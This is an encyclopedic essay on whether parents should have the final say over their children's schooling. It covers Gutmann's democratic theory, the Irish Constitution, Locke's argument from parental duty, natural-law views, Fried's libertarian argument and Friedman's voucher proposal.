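# Parental sovereignty over schooling and the democratic case against the "state of families"

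## Who should have the final say over a child's schooling

Parental sovereignty over schooling is the view that parents, rather than any public body, should have the final say over what their children learn. It is one answer to the question "Who should have authority to shape the education of future citizens?", on which the American political theorist Amy Gutmann built her book *Democratic Education* (1987, revised 1999). *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*, a set of lecture notes on the book (Hauptli 2026), records that Gutmann calls this the central question of democratic education. Her wording is slightly slanted because it describes children by their future public role, whereas a parent would more naturally ask who decides what *my* child learns.

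Someone has to decide how children are educated, since children don't choose their own first teachers. Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & Democratic Education*, treats education as a form of government in which the old govern the young and the knowledgeable govern the ignorant. At home, the question of who should govern rarely comes up because parents just do it. It comes up over schools because governments compel attendance and pay most of the bills, and because people who disagree about God, sex or their country's history have to settle on a curriculum. Bowman (2024), in *The New Parents' Rights Movement, Education, and Equality*, describes how American parents have for decades asked to take their children out of sex education, or out of public schools altogether to attend private schools or be taught at home.

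### Gutmann's four answers

Gutmann sorts the possible answers into four and names each after a kind of state.

In the family state, the government acts as the sole parent of every child. It alone decides what the good life is, and it raises children to want that life. Gutmann's model for it is Plato's *Republic*, where, as Bowman recounts, the state takes children from their families at a young age and educates them together.

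In the state of families, parents alone hold authority over their children's education. *Republican Citizenship in a Democratic Society* (Sherry, 1988), a review of Gutmann's book, summarizes its defenders as arguing either that parents best protect their children's future interests or that parents have a natural right to educate them.

In the state of individuals, neither parents nor government may steer a child towards one way of life. Professional educators therefore run the schools, stay neutral and try to give the child as much choice as possible later in life. Gutmann connects this answer with the nineteenth-century English philosopher John Stuart Mill.

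Gutmann proposes a "democratic state of education", in which parents, citizens and professional educators share authority over schooling. The aim is for citizens to deliberate together about how their society shapes its next generation, which she calls "conscious social reproduction". Two rules limit the authority of all three groups. Nonrepression forbids using education to stifle rational deliberation about different ideas of the good life and the good society. Nondiscrimination forbids denying any educable child an education adequate for taking part in democratic politics.

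### An invented case

Suppose two parents belong to a small religious community. They want a school that will teach their daughter to read, do arithmetic and follow their faith, but not teach her about other religions or how laws are made.

The parents are kind, the girl is healthy and happy, and she learns to read at the usual age, so there are no easy grounds for overruling her parents. The remaining disagreement is about what a girl growing up in this society ought to know and who gets to decide.

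### Authority, choice and sovereignty

The phrase "parents' rights" covers at least three claims, only one of which is parental sovereignty, but people on both sides of this debate use it as if it had one meaning.

The mildest claim is that parents have authority over their children, meaning the power to make decisions for them. Nearly everybody, including Gutmann, accepts this to some degree. She writes that parents command a domain of moral education within the family that is, and should remain, "largely immune from external control" (quoted in Hauptli's *Supplement For Third Class* (2023), an earlier set of his notes). The invented parents may take their daughter to worship, teach her their prayers and tell her at supper that the neighbours' religion is mistaken. Of the four answers, only Plato's gives anyone a reason to stop them. But this authority settles very little about schools,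 because other people can also have authority over the child.

A stronger claim is that parents may choose among schools that meet a public standard that somebody else sets. Bowman quotes a 2022 draft of the *Restatement of Children and the Law*, the American Law Institute's summary of American law in the field, which gives parents broad authority to choose among schools and methods, including home teaching, as long as the child gets "a sound, basic education". International law is similar. Kilkelly, in *Religion and Education*, describes the parents' right in a United Nations covenant in force since 1976 as a right to choose their child's school subject to minimum educational standards. Whether the invented parents could have the school they want under such a rule depends on the standard. If it includes some teaching about government, they may not be able to, however many schools they can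 choose from.

Parental sovereignty is the claim that no public body may override parents' decisions about schooling, except in cases of abuse or neglect. If it is correct, parents may send their daughter to the school they choose, and officials who think her education too narrow can only tell them so.

Parents can have either choice or sovereignty without the other. A country might pay for many kinds of schools and inspect every one closely, which would give parents a lot of choice but no sovereignty. Or parents might have the final say in a valley with only one school, where they could use that power only to refuse.

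A parent's sovereignty also extends only to their own child. Bowman argues that since mid-2021 a newer American movement has gone beyond asking for exemptions and pressed for policies that change what public schools teach everyone's children. Bowman describes the movement's aims in a critic's terms, but the distinction is a good one whichever side one takes. A parent who gets a book removed from a school library has made a decision for other families, some of whom may have wanted the book, and a consistent believer in parental sovereignty ought to find that awkward.

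Defenders of parents often call parental authority "primary", which is easily confused with "final". Public Discourse (2016), in a sympathetic review of a book by Melissa Moschella, holds that parents have primary authority over their children "even if that authority is partially shared with the state". Primary authority belongs to whoever decides first, or decides most things, while final authority belongs to whoever prevails in a disagreement. A trial judge has primary but not final authority, because a higher court can reverse her. So calling parents the primary educators does not settle whether they should prevail when they and officials disagree about a child's schooling.

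In the 1993 article, Gutmann opposes claims to "exclusive (or ultimate)" educational authority, whether by parents, professionals or philosopher-kings. If parents had exclusive authority, nobody else would have any, whereas ultimate authority would let others make decisions that parents could overrule. Gutmann defines the state of families by exclusive authority, but a believer in parental sovereignty needs to claim only ultimate authority for parents. The state could still run schools, publish a model curriculum and pay for everything, as long as it yielded when a parent refused.

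Even when authority over schooling is shared, the question of who has the final say remains. Gutmann writes that democratic governments keep "ultimate (although by no means exclusive)" responsibility for nonrepression and nondiscrimination, even where private bodies operate the schools. Her proposal therefore gives the public the final say on those two limits.

### What "final" means

If parents have the final say over a child's schooling, nobody else may make the decision for them or punish them for it. Grandparents, teachers and ministers of education may still criticize the decision and try to change the parents' minds. A believer in parental sovereignty can also admit that parents sometimes choose badly.

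The usual exception to parents' authority is abuse and neglect. Humanum Review's *The Pre-Political Origins of Parental Rights*, which argues that this authority is natural and does not come from the state, quotes the US Supreme Court's rejection of the notion that government should supersede parents "in all cases because some parents abuse and neglect children". On this view, when some parents mistreat their children, officials gain a reason to act against those parents but no general licence to supervise the rest. To use the exception, an official has to show what is going wrong for a particular child, whereas a curriculum standard binds every parent in advance, whether or not anyone has shown that a child has come to harm.

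The answer then depends on how broadly one reads "neglect". The draft Restatement that Bowman quotes defines educational neglect as a parent's failure to take the steps that attendance laws require to provide a sound basic education. It describes such an education as one that prepares children to take part in the economy, society and democratic self-government. Under those definitions, the hypothetical parents seem open to a charge of neglect, since their daughter will learn nothing about how laws are made. But an exception that wide would reduce parental sovereignty to a choice among approved schools, because parents would lose their authority whenever they departed from the public's idea of a proper education.

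Parental sovereignty is a separate position only if neglect is defined narrowly, for example as leaving a child with no schooling at all, or without skills like reading and arithmetic that almost any adult life requires. The daughter has those skills, so by this definition nobody is neglecting her and her parents' choice stands. But anyone who counts illiteracy as neglect has agreed that the public may insist on some education, so part of the dispute is over how much. The sovereigntist's best reply is probably that nearly everyone, including the child's parents, would agree that a child who cannot read is badly off, while the parties disagree about the value of learning about other creeds.

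### The clause in the Irish Constitution

Hauptli notes that Gutmann cites the Constitution of Ireland in a footnote on page 29 of her book. The footnote is part of Gutmann's answer to readers who might suspect that she invented the state of families just to refute it.

In Article 41.1.1 of the *Constitution of Ireland*, as reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the State accepts that families are the natural building blocks of society and that the family, as a moral body, has "inalienable and imprescriptible rights, antecedent and superior to all positive law". Inalienable rights are rights that their holder cannot give away, and imprescriptible rights do not lapse through disuse. Positive law is law that human beings enact. "Antecedent" means that the family had its rights before any parliament existed, and "superior" means that an act of parliament should give way where it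 conflicts with them.

The idea is older than Ireland's 1937 constitution. Civitas' *Family and state in education* traces a version of it to *Rerum Novarum*, the papal encyclical of 1891. The encyclical holds that the state can neither abolish nor absorb parental authority, because that authority has the same source as human life. *The Family vs. the State* (2020), an American law article, compares the Irish and US constitutions and argues for amending the latter to protect the rights of the family, though it acknowledges that passing an amendment would be difficult.

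The Irish clause concerns families in general, but it bears directly on schools. Doyle, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin, starts from it when setting out the constitutional position on education. The next article is about schooling itself. In Article 42.1, which the Irish Human Rights Commission's *IHRC Discussion paper Part 5* (2010) quotes, the State acknowledges the family as the child's "primary and natural educator" and guarantees to respect the "inalienable right and duty of parents" to provide for the child's education. Parents may do this at home, in private schools, or in schools that the State recognises or sets up.

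Without Article 42.3, Ireland's constitution would create something close to a state of families on paper. That article requires the State, "as guardian of the common good", to ensure that children receive "a certain minimum education, moral, intellectual and social". Mr Justice Charleton of the Supreme Court set this power beside the parents' rights in a judgment reproduced by Atheist Ireland, a secularist campaign group. The minimum can change, because the State sets it "in view of actual conditions". According to HSLDA, an American association that defends home schooling, Mrs Justice Denham took those words to include the primary school curriculum, the circumstances of the child and family, and the general educational standard of the time. She also mentioned how common computers had become, from which HSLDA infers that the minimum might one day include some computer literacy.

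The State's power to intervene for a particular child is separate and has a much higher threshold. According to legalblog.ie, an Irish legal website, there must be an immediate and fundamental threat to the child's capacity to function as a human person, arising from "an exceptional dereliction of duty" by the parents. This test is close to what sovereigntists mean by their exception. The minimum education requirement does not resemble that exception, because the State can impose it on parents who have not failed in any way.

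The words Gutmann cited are unchanged, but in 2012 Irish voters approved an amendment under which the State affirms the natural and imprescriptible rights of all children. *Constitutional Issues*, on legalblog.ie, explains that the amendment answered the criticism that the constitution protected the family as an institution over the individual child. In March 2024 voters rejected a proposal to extend the family article to "other durable relationships" besides marriage, a defeat that The Critic, a British opinion magazine, called comprehensive.

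Ireland has written into its constitution the sovereigntist's premise that the family's rights do not come from the state. But it has not handed schooling over to parents entirely, since the next article lets the State set a minimum standard. In the terms used above, Irish parents have primary authority and a wide choice of schools, but they fall short of sovereignty to the extent that they must meet that standard.

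If the invented parents lived in Ireland, they could teach their daughter at home or send her to a school of their own faith. It is less clear whether they could keep her from learning anything about how laws are made. The article requires a minimum education that is "social" as well as moral and intellectual, but it doesn't list subjects. An official could argue that a girl who has never heard of a parliament lacks a minimum social education. Her parents could answer that she is learning to live well among the people she will actually live with.

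## Locke's argument from parents' duty

The Irish Constitution declared that the family's rights are older than any law, without arguing for it. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) had already argued for something close to it in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that parents have power over their children because they have a duty to look after them, whether or not there is a government. People now often cite Locke as an early champion of parents' rights over schooling. Tuckness (2010), in *Locke on education and the rights of parents*, finds this somewhat ironic, because in his own day Locke was famous for limiting the rights of fathers.

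### Filmer's fathers and kings

Locke was answering Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who had died in 1653. In *Patriarcha, or the Natural Power of Kings* (1680), Filmer argued that nobody is born free, because every child is born subject to a father. He calls this subjection "the fountain of all regal authority". In his account, Adam ruled his children as a king, the patriarchs inherited his lordship, and later kings are, or count as, the heirs of those first fathers. A father and a king therefore have the same rights and differ only in how many people they rule. To show how far a father's power once went, Filmer cites Judah, who in the Bible sentences his daughter-in-law to death. The father of a family, he writes, governs "by no other law than by his own will". Filmer adds that the law of nature binds every father to do his best for his family, but that no nation lets children take action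 against a father who governs them unjustly.

Filmer's theory serves ordinary parents badly, though it looks like one that a believer in parental sovereignty would welcome. Filmer accepts that a father's power over his child is "subordinate to the power of the magistrate". He treats the king as the father of the whole people and lists instructing them among the king's tasks. In Gutmann's terms, this is closer to the family state than to the state of families. Locke noticed the same problem, arguing that if political power were fatherly power, the prince would hold all of it and an ordinary subject would have none over his own children.

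Locke attacks the foundation of Filmer's theory in *Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*, a chapter of his *First Treatise*. Some people held that fathers have absolute power over their children because they gave them life. Locke replies that giving somebody a thing does not always include a right to take it back. He also argues that God, not the father, gives life, since a man who had really made his child would be able to explain how its body works and repair it. Most fathers, he adds, think only of their own pleasure when they conceive a child. And if begetting a child did confer power, the mother would have an equal share in it, "if not the greater", since she nourishes the child in her own body. Power held jointly by two people is a poor model for monarchy, and Locke says that Filmer's principles would also produce "as many kings as there are fathers".

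Locke had to limit the power of fathers as well as kings. He thought that only their own consent could put adults under a government. If he had only denied that kings are fathers, fathers would have remained absolute, and nobody with a living father would have been free to give that consent.

### From the child's needs to the parents' power

Locke's positive argument begins with the claim that children are not born in a "full state of equality, though they are born to it". By equality he means that nobody is naturally subject to anybody else's will, not that people are equal in talent or virtue. Freedom, for Locke, is the ability to direct one's own life within a law, and a person needs reason to know what the law is. An infant lacks reason, so the law of nature does not yet bind him and he is not yet free. Locke writes that releasing a child from all control at that stage would "thrust him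 out amongst brutes".

Somebody must therefore reason on the child's behalf for some years, and Locke gives this job to the parents because they have a duty to do it, not because the child belongs to them. The law of nature obliges all parents to "preserve, nourish, and educate" their children, whom they should regard as God's workmanship, and they answer to God for how they do it.

Locke then argues that parents' power over their children "arises from that duty". This is hard to dispute. A mother who must keep a two-year-old alive has to be allowed to carry him out of the road, even against his will, and a father who must educate a child has to be able to decide what the child does in the morning. But the duty justifies only as much power as it requires, and Locke calls this power "rather the privilege of children, and duty of parents". He accepts that it ends when the child reaches the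 age of reason, which the law of England put at twenty-one. It never extends to the child's life, or to property that the child has earned or received from others. A father has it only "as he is guardian of his children", so he loses it if he stops caring for his child, and a foster-father who takes in an abandoned child gains it.

Locke next separates parental from political power. A ruler can make standing laws for adults and enforce them with death, whereas a mother governs her children for a few years and cannot make rules that bind them for life. Grown children still owe their parents honour, but not obedience. Even a king owes his mother honour, Locke remarks, but this gives her no authority over his government. A father also cannot pass his political allegiance to his son. A son who inherits land must accept the government that goes with it, but he may refuse the land, and he is otherwise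 as free as his father was to choose a commonwealth.

Locke claims that parents keep their power when they join a political society, and have "as much right" to their children's subjection as parents living without any government. This claim is especially useful to believers in parental sovereignty because, if parents' authority did not come from the government, officials cannot treat it as a licence they issued and may revoke.

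Still, the sentence means only that parents lose none of their power by entering society, not that laws may never restrict how they use it. Locke defines an adult's own freedom as the liberty to dispose of his person and possessions "within the allowance of those laws under which he is". For him, then, a right can be older than government and still be subject to regulation. He even gives the law a small role in the chapter on parental power, where it supplies a guardian for a son whose father dies without naming one.

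### Locke's preference for a tutor at home

Part of Locke's reputation as a defender of parents comes from a different book, *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), which grew out of letters to his friend Edward Clarke about bringing up a son. Locke recommends that a gentleman's son learn at home under a tutor. His main argument, in section 70, is that a child's company influences him more than any rule or lecture, and at school that company is other boys, who teach each other rudeness and trickery. However hard a schoolmaster works, he cannot watch fifty or a hundred pupils outside lessons or attend to the manners of each. Locke admits that a boy who stays at home may turn out shy and know little of the world. But he thinks that conversation with adults cures shyness, while a young man who loses his virtue seldom recovers it. He complains that fathers who choose school risk their sons'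 innocence "for a little Greek and Latin".

These claims about what works best do not establish that parents have a right to decide. A government with complete control over education could accept every one of them and order all gentlemen to hire tutors. Tuckness also points out that Locke was comparing home with the schools of his own time, which kept a boy away from his family for all but a few weeks of the year. Nathan Tarcov, another Locke scholar whom Tuckness cites, suggests that Locke was partly objecting to boarding. Day schools today send children home every afternoon, though Locke's worry about what children learn from each other still applies.

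In section 70, Locke says that parents must "in great measure" settle the matter according to their "circumstances and conveniences", which sounds more like a remark about household budgets than about jurisdiction. In the dedication, he writes that educating children well is the duty and concern of parents, and that the welfare of the nation depends on it. He doesn't say what should happen if parents and nation disagree. He proposed publicly funded "work schools" for poor children, so he must have thought public money had some place in education.

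### Whether Locke belongs in the state of families

Tuckness names Gutmann among those who think Locke takes parents' rights over education too far. He reports her objection that Locke fails to recognise the state's legitimate claim to produce citizens with the skills and knowledge that democratic self-government requires. This objection is part of her wider case for shared authority. Tuckness also reports a harsher criticism from Carrig, who starts from Locke's estimate that nine people in ten are what they are because of their education. Carrig argues that if this is true and parents control education, then parents rule their children more thoroughly than any tyrant rules his subjects.

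Tuckness disputes Gutmann's reading of Locke, though not her view that the state has an interest in its future citizens. His evidence comes from Locke's writings on religious toleration, where Locke held that people form different societies for different purposes and that each society may act only for its own. Otherwise, Locke said, there would be no difference between a family and the East India Company. Families exist to raise children, churches to save souls, and governments to protect life, liberty and property. But a church and a government can each have a legitimate reason, within its own purpose, to make rules about the same act.

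In *Letter Concerning Toleration*, Locke gives the example of a congregation that wants to sacrifice a calf. Any man may kill his own calf at home, so the government should not forbid him to do it in church. But if disease has destroyed much of the country's cattle and the government bans all slaughter until the herds recover, the congregation must do without its sacrifice. Locke says that such a law "is not made about a religious, but a political matter", because it serves a civil purpose.

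Tuckness applies the same reasoning to parents. Raising children is the family's business, so the presumption favours parental control. The government may still restrict that control for a civil purpose, for example by requiring children to learn reading or science so that the country has a working economy and can defend itself. It may not require a lesson merely because it would make the child a better or more knowledgeable person, since that is a reason for parents to act on, not governments. Parents who think a law sincerely made for a civil purpose violates their faith may disobey it and accept the punishment. If they think the law is really an attempt to change their religion, they may treat it as an illegitimate use of force and resist.

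Locke never applied the cattle example to schools. The analogy is Tuckness's, and it is imperfect, because the ban on slaughter affects churches only incidentally, as part of a rule that covers everyone, whereas a compulsory curriculum directly regulates the upbringing of children, which is what families exist for. But Locke offers a closer case a few paragraphs earlier in the same letter. He says that a magistrate who believes washing infants protects them from a disease, and thinks the matter serious enough for a law, may order parents to do it, but may not order them to have their infants baptised, even though baptism also wets the child. The washing law directly concerns the care of children, and Locke makes no exception for parents who object.

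A lesson, unlike a wash, may change what a child believes. The phrase "civil purpose" is also a problem, because officials can describe almost anything on a school timetable as good for the economy or national defence, including things they want for other reasons. Locke saw the danger and warned magistrates against oppressing a church "under pretence of public good", but a warning is a weak safeguard. Tuckness considers the objection that Locke later let magistrates act against vice in general, which would give the state even more power. He answers that Locke probably came to see that the virtues he cared about all affect civil interests. This reading makes Locke consistent, but it also makes civil interests a very broad category, since Locke's list of virtues includes politeness.

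Ruderman and Godwin (2000), in *Liberalism and Parental Control of Education*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Locke's separation of parental and political power. They argue that the state, in which they include local school boards, ignores this separation and acts illiberally when it takes educational authority away from parents. In their view, the American philosopher John Dewey, Gutmann and the philosopher of education Eamonn Callan all break with Locke and Mill by allowing the state to override parents in the name of equality, autonomy or democratic deliberation. They predict that this will lead to more "ethical servility" (roughly, unthinking deference to values chosen by someone else) and fewer reasonable ways of life to choose from.

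Liberal theorists usually accuse parents of making children servile, and Ruderman and Godwin can fairly make the same charge against the state. If one authority taught every child in a country the same values, those children might well defer to that authority, and they would meet fewer adults who had grown up differently. The worry is much weaker when the state only requires every child to learn how laws are made and leaves the rest to parents.

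As a reading of Locke, though, the argument has a gap. Locke's separation of powers shows that a government may not take over the parents' job, but not who should prevail when the government is doing its own job and gets in the parents' way. He separates church and state just as firmly, yet he still lets the state ban the slaughter. Ruderman and Godwin do have a strong Lockean case against officials who defend a curriculum purely as good for the child, with no civil reason. Such officials are acting as parents, and Tuckness agrees that Locke would not allow it.

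They could also quote Locke's remark in *Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*, where he agrees with Filmer that if parents have a power from God and nature, "no inferior power of men can limit" it. Locke uses this rule only to show that a father cannot deprive a mother of the honour her children owe her. Honour lasts for life and carries no power to command, so the remark is weak evidence about who controls a child's lessons, even though it sounds like parental sovereignty when taken alone.

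The political theorist Rita Koganzon gives liberals a different reason to want strong parents. *Authoritative Homes*, a sympathetic First Things review of her book *Liberal States, Authoritarian Families*, explains that she contrasts Locke with Thomas Hobbes, who wanted children to value the sovereign's law as a curb on their fathers. Locke weakened authority in public life, but on her reading he kept it in the family as "a hedge against the power of fashion, custom, and opinion", because people who have stopped obeying kings and priests may start obeying the crowd. A child who learns at home, away from peer pressure, to judge and refuse his own desires will be better at resisting the crowd when he grows up, so the family prepares citizens without making them rehearse civic principles.

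Koganzon's interpretation fits section 70 well, where Locke complains at length about schoolboys. It also gives liberals a reason to be wary of letting a democratic majority set the lessons, since majority opinion is one of the things children are supposed to learn to resist. But the authority she describes is "narrow and strictly pedagogical", and it is justified by the independence of the adult it produces, so it supports some parents better than others. The invented parents of the small religious community would certainly shield their daughter from outside fashions, but not from the community's own customs and opinions, which may well be stronger. In a sentence that Tuckness quotes, Locke hoped for parents bold enough to consult their own reason about their children's education instead of relying wholly on "Old Custom".

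Locke gives parents primary but not exclusive authority over education and places the burden of justification on the government, so he does not belong in the state of families as Gutmann defines it. Parents have the final say on religion, but probably not on subjects in which the public has a genuine civil interest, although that limit depends on accepting Tuckness's analogy. Under this view, the invented parents could refuse a lesson whose purpose was to loosen their daughter's faith, but they would have more trouble refusing one on how laws are made. Whether they could refuse a lesson about other religions would depend on why the government wanted it. Keeping the peace between neighbours would be a better reason than broadening her mind.

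### The natural-law version

Locke traces the parents' duty to God and the law of nature, which puts him close to an older Catholic tradition. In that tradition, natural law is a moral law that people can know by reason, whatever laws their rulers have made. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that children "belong" to their parents until they reach the age of free will. An essay from Civitas that draws on his tradition rejects the word "belong" because children are not possessions. It argues instead that parents are best placed to make certain decisions about their children's education because they are so close to them, and that parents' rights in these matters rank above the state's.

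The case against official interference depends on which of these reasons one accepts. If a child belonged to her parents, an official who interfered would be taking something of theirs. But if parents are merely best placed to decide for her, an official can reply that somebody else is better placed to decide a particular question, such as whether she needs glasses.

Modern defenders of parental rights often start from obligation, as Locke did. An essay in Public Discourse calls these rights "the flip side of parental obligations". On this view, parents have serious personal responsibilities to their child, and they cannot carry them out in good conscience unless they can decide how to do so. They therefore need "a kind of sphere of sovereignty" in which they can make controversial decisions free from state coercion. The sphere is largest in religious and moral education because that work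 matters most for parents to do personally. Parents would have these duties even if there were no state, so the authority that goes with them does not come from the state either, which is why these writers call it "pre-political".

In *Parental Rights*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research institute, Moschella (2020) holds that parents have a fundamental right to direct their children's education, including by teaching them at home. She argues that the state must respect that right unless it "has a compelling case". How close this comes to parental sovereignty depends on what counts as compelling. If a country's need for citizens who understand its government counts, parents have something closer to Locke's presumption than to the final say.

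The natural-law writers are arguing against people who would give parents much less authority. Humanum Review describes a proposal by the legal scholars Anne Dailey and Laura Rosenbury, under which the law would defer less to parents and the state could enforce its own view of a child's best interests even when fit parents disagreed. If this opponent's summary is accurate, parents could decide only as long as officials agreed with them. The argument from obligation is strongest against such a rule, because a mother can't fulfil a responsibility to raise her son according to her conscience if somebody else makes every contested decision.

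The natural-law version differs from Locke's on whether anyone else can carry out the parents' duty. Locke says that a father may entrust his son's education to others, and that an apprentice owes much of his obedience to his master for the time being. In his account, parental power belongs to whoever is caring for the child. The Public Discourse essay treats the most important parts of this work as the parents' own, somewhat like secular theories that ground parental rights in the value of family relationships. This gives parents a stronger claim against officials than Locke's account does, but it makes it harder to explain why a devoted adoptive mother should have the same authority as a biological one, which Locke can explain easily.

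### When parents perform the duty badly

If parents have power only because they have a duty, it seems natural that they should lose the power when they neglect the duty. Locke accepts this for a father who abandons his child, but he says much less about a parent who stays and raises the child badly. He thinks God has given parents so much tenderness that there is "little fear" of their being too severe, and that most of them err in the other direction. He knew there were exceptions. When Filmer's side pointed to nations in which fathers sold or abandoned their children, Locke answered in the *First Treatise* with a report of people in Peru who fattened and ate theirs, to show that nobody can prove a right from a practice. But in his chapter on parental power, he gives no official the job of finding out whether parents are failing. He writes that parents are accountable to God, and a believer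 in parental sovereignty may take that to mean that they are accountable to nobody else.

Locke's limits on parental power do at least cover violence. In his account, a father never has power over his child's life, and governments exist to protect lives. So an official who rescues a child from a murderous father does not override any parental right.

Bad education by loving parents is a harder case. Tuckness reads Locke as recognising a right to make foolish choices in raising children. Some such right is unavoidable, since few parents would keep their authority if every mistake forfeited it. A power that comes from a duty can also be final. A supreme court, for example, has its power so that it can decide cases correctly, but its mistaken decisions stand because someone has to make the final decision. So parents' holding their power for the child's sake does not by itself refute parental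 sovereignty.

The sovereigntist has to explain why parents should have the final say. The usual reasons are that they know and love the child, and that the obligation is theirs. These are good reasons for giving parents most decisions, but they are less convincing when the question is whether the parents themselves have failed. A supreme court also has the final say, but it at least hears both sides and does not usually judge its own conduct. Here the parents would be judging themselves, and the child would have nowhere to appeal. Locke was trying to get away from this arrangement, which Filmer had described without embarrassment.

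For Locke, the parents' duty includes bringing a child to the point where her own reason can guide her, and she must be able to understand the law she lives under. He writes that a man is free under the law of England because he has "a capacity of knowing that law". One could therefore argue that the invented parents are leaving part of their duty undone, since they want their daughter to learn nothing about how laws are made. They could reply that Locke asks for a capacity rather than a course of lessons, and that their daughter can read, so as a grown woman she can look up the law for herself. That is a fair reading of Locke, although she would need to know that there was a law to look up.

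## The libertarian argument from freedom and markets

Locke based parents' power over their children on the duties parents owe them. Libertarians tend to start from the parents' own freedom instead. This has led them to two different arguments about schooling, which people often confuse. In *Right and Wrong* (1978), the American legal scholar Charles Fried treats shaping a child's values as part of a parent's own liberty. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1955 that governments should pay for schools without running them. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other, and Friedman's does not lead to parental sovereignty.

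### Fried's step from one's own values to a child's

Fried claims that a parent's right to form her child's values is an extension of her more basic right to form her own, so nobody may interfere with either. The idea is appealing because a mother could fairly say she had lost part of her freedom if officials let her believe whatever she liked but sent her son to lessons designed to undo her teaching.

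How much this would establish depends on what kind of right it is. In *Persons and Consequences*, a review of Fried's book, Munzer (1979) explains that Fried recognises positive rights, such as a claim to a fair share of society's resources, and negative rights, which protect against interference such as assault or false arrest. Fried holds that violating a right is always wrong, even if the violation would reduce suffering, though Munzer suspects that he means this only of negative rights. If parents had a right of that kind, an official could not override it by showing that the child would be better off with a broader education, whereas Locke gave parents only a presumption in their favour. But Munzer also complains that Fried does not explain how we know what the moral norms are or why they are absolute. A parental right based on Fried's system has the same weakness.

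The more serious difficulty is in extending a woman's freedom to form her own values to forming her daughter's, since it is the daughter who lives with the result. Mill (1859) objected to treating the two alike in *On Liberty*. He thought that a person should be free in his own concerns, but not "free to do as he likes in acting for another" on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. He complained that people guard a father's control over his children more jealously than their own freedom, as if the children were literally a part of him. *Special Agents*, an essay on parental authority, similarly argues that an adult who lived under the control parents routinely have over children would count as oppressed. Parental control therefore needs a justification separate from the parent's own freedom.

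A defender of Fried might reply that raising children is a large part of many people's plans for their lives, so whoever controls the upbringing also controls the parent. That is true, but many plans depend on other people, who may refuse to go along with them. A man may spend thirty years building up a shop for his son, and the son may still choose other work. A small child cannot refuse in this way, so somebody has to decide for her, but that is no reason to count the decision as part of the parent's freedom.

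A better argument is that somebody has to shape a young child's values, and officials who push parents aside will only substitute their own. This argument is respectable, but it depends on which guardian would do the job better, so it is closer to Locke than to Fried. It can't establish an absolute right, because officials might do better on some questions.

Fried's account of social roles may support parents' claims better than his account of rights. As Munzer describes it, doctors, lawyers and friends may give more to their patients, clients and friends than fairness would otherwise allow, and the community may not interfere with these roles for the common good. A parent could claim the same freedom to spend generously on her own child, in both time and money. But a child, unlike a lawyer's client, can't choose or dismiss the person acting for him, so the comparison explains why parents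 may favour their children better than it explains why they may control them.

The extension would also permit more than most parents would want. An adult may refuse any lesson, including lessons in reading. If her right over her son's education is the same right, she may refuse those lessons for him too, and even a narrow exception for neglect becomes hard to defend.

### Friedman's case for requiring and paying

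The negative right that Fried relies on forbids interference but gives parents no claim to public money. Milton Friedman's (1955) proposal in *The Role of Government in Education* is largely about money, and it rests on a less confident view of parents. His ultimate aim is the freedom of the individual, "or more realistically the family", but he admits that children are not yet responsible individuals, and that treating their parents as responsible for them rests in considerable measure on "expediency rather than principle". Fried, however, needs a principle to justify treating parents this way.

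Friedman wants government mainly to enforce contracts, prevent coercion and keep markets free. He allows it to do more on three grounds. The first is natural monopoly, where there is room for only one supplier, and the second is concern for children and others who cannot act responsibly for themselves. His argument about schools rests mainly on the third, "neighborhood effects", which arise when one person's action harms or benefits other people and there is no practical way to make anyone pay for the harm or benefit.

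In his view, schooling has such effects because a stable democracy needs most citizens to be literate, have some basic knowledge and share some values. When a boy learns to read, his neighbours gain a little from living among voters who can read, but nobody can work out how much each neighbour gained and charge them for it.

Friedman thinks the most obvious response is to require every child to receive a minimum amount of education of a specified kind, much as governments already require building owners to meet safety standards. But an owner who cannot afford the repairs can sell the building, while taking a child away from parents who cannot afford school would conflict with a society built on families.

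He would prefer that parents pay for the required education themselves if most of them could, partly because parents who bore the full cost of having children would consider it when deciding how many to have. But this education is expensive, and families differ in income and size, so he accepts that government should pay. His case for government payment covers general education and, at higher levels, the preparation of citizens and community leaders, but not training as a vet, a beautician or a dentist, because the student recovers the cost through higher earnings. For students in such training, he suggests that government advance the money in return for a share of their later income above a set amount.

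### Why he separates funding from running schools

Neither requiring children to be schooled nor paying for their schooling gives government a reason to own schools. Friedman thinks people seldom noticed this because governments had always paid for education by covering schools' running costs, so paying for education and owning schools looked like one decision.

Friedman separates them with a voucher. Parents would receive up to a fixed sum per child per year to spend at any "approved" school, and could add their own money. Businesses and non-profits could run the schools. Government would check that each school met minimum standards, such as teaching some common content, much as it inspects restaurants for cleanliness. His model was the American programme for veterans of the Second World War, who could spend a yearly sum at any institution that met certain standards. Near the end of the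 essay, he describes the money as going to "each child, through his parents", which makes the parents sound more like trustees than owners.

In 1955, a family unhappy with its public school could move house, pay private fees on top of its taxes, or complain through what Friedman calls "cumbrous political channels". The main benefit of a voucher for parents is that they could change schools instead, and schools would have to compete to keep them. Friedman expected this competition to produce more kinds of school and to make teachers' pay respond to demand. He was prompted by principle rather than by bad schools. In a later editorial, quoted in the Anchor Rising blog post *Milton Friedman on School Choice*, he recalled that he and his wife had been satisfied with their own public schools, and that his interest was "in the philosophy of a free society".

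He thought a mixed system came closest to being justified. Governments would go on running some schools, and parents who sent their children elsewhere would receive the estimated cost of a public place. He did not favor a fully private system because a village may have only enough children for one school, which would give a private owner a monopoly.

### Common values and segregated schools

Friedman concedes that there is "considerable force" in the objection that schools of different faiths would teach conflicting values and divide the country. But he argues that, carried to its extreme, this objection would justify forcing every child into a government school, and he sees no clear line between teaching the values a stable society needs and indoctrinating people. He also suggests that vouchers might leave fewer children in religious schools. Churches could already subsidise their own schools,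 while few other private schools could compete with free public ones, so vouchers might do most for schools that did not yet exist. He made this prediction about parents' choices before anyone had tried vouchers on a large scale.

In a long footnote, Friedman explains that when the essay was nearly finished, he learned that several southern states were considering a similar arrangement to evade the Supreme Court's ruling against segregation. At first he counted this against his proposal, but he changed his mind. He deplored segregation, and if schools had to be public, he preferred compulsory integration to compulsory segregation. Under a private system, however, parents could choose white, black or mixed schools, and opponents of prejudice could try to persuade them until mixed schools displaced the others. He acknowledged that a government could also attach conditions to the money, for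 or against segregation.

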